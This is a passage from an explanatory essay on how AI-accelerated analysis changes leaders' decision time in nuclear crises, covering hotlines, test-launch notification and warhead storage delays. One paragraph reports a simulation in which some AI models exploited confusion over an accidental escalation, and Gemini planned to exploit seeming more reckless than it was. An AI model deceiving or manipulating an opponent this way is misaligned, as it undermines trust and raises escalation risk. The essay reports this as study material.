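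Faster analysis can also leave leaders more of a fixed period to think. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), writing about conflict in space at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, said that AI could strengthen deterrence by helping leaders assess threats sooner and better in a crisis, though they also saw unresolved problems. In the missile example, if a model could do the five minutes of detection and confirmation in 10 seconds, the leader would have almost 15 minutes instead of 10. A model that took 150 seconds would still leave 12 and a half minutes.

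The two positions partly concern different time limits. A missile's flight time is fixed, so the leader can use the minutes that faster analysis saves. In a longer crisis, the time available depends on how soon the opponent acts, and the opponent may have the same technology. Suppose each side used to act every three days and spent one of them on analysis, leaving its leader two days to think. If AI cuts the analysis to an hour but both sides now act every 12 hours, the leader has 11 hours. A government gains thinking time only if its analysis time shrinks by more hours than the time before its opponent's next move.

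Even then, the leader has to use the extra time. A president who receives a confident recommendation with 12 minutes left might rubber-stamp it, as commanders may do with air strikes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, blames such rubber-stamping on short decision windows as well as automation bias. An adviser would use the time better if it showed which evidence is missing and what another five minutes of waiting would reveal, rather than only delivering a verdict sooner.

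### Hotlines and agreed delays

Governments can also agree to speed up communication between them. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, translate and deliver, and in 1963 the two governments set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link. In the earlier example, one side commits itself after 10 seconds and the other after 150, so a message that took five minutes arrived too late. If it took one minute, the slower side would hear of the commitment 80 seconds before making its own and could give way, which would prevent the collision but leave the prize to the side that decided faster.

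A quick message also has to be believed. Payne's simulation allowed a model to tell its opponent that an escalation had been an accident. Some models preferred to exploit the confusion, and Gemini planned to use the impression that it was more reckless than it was. This is Fearon's problem of private information again. A government that launched a missile by mistake has good reason to say so, but one that launched it deliberately might make the same claim to delay retaliation. Evidence the other side can check, such as the government's remaining missiles standing down in view of satellites, would be more persuasive than a faster communication line.

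An agreed delay gives both sides time for such checks. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have had an agreement to give at least 24 hours' notice of test launches of long-range missiles, which makes it less likely that a warning system will mistake a test for an attack. A stronger measure would be to store warheads apart from their missiles. Let it take D hours to put them back, and let the other side need d hours to detect that this has started. It then has

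warning time = D − d

hours before an attack is possible. With a delay of 24 hours, a monitoring system that recognises the preparations after one hour leaves 23 hours for diplomacy, and one that needs 15 hours leaves nine. Both are far longer than the 10 minutes in the missile example, so an agreed delay helps the side with the slower model most.

The objection to this delay is that one side may cheat. If both sides need 24 hours to prepare, a cheater detected after one hour will be ready one hour before its victim, and a cheater detected after 15 hours will have a 15-hour lead. A longer delay gives the victim more warning but does not shorten the lead. The lead stays short only if cheating is detected quickly and both sides need the same time to prepare. In a tense crisis, one side might also start putting warheads back on its missiles as a precaution and set off a race to rearm. Missiles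 on hidden submarines reduce the danger, because a lead of a few hours helps an attacker little if it cannot destroy them. But those submarines would have to be exempt from the delay, and the other side would still have to fear their missiles.

A good delay would also slow only the dangerous orders. Returning warheads to missiles should take a day, for example, while an order to stand down should take effect immediately. Some exchanges similarly delay incoming trades but let market makers cancel at once.

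Governments would find it much harder to agree on a delay inside software than on a physical one. Each could promise that its AI system will wait a day before recommending an attack, but the other side could not check this by satellite, and a programmer could remove the wait in seconds. Moving hundreds of warheads takes trucks, cranes and many hours, so the other side has a chance to see it happening.
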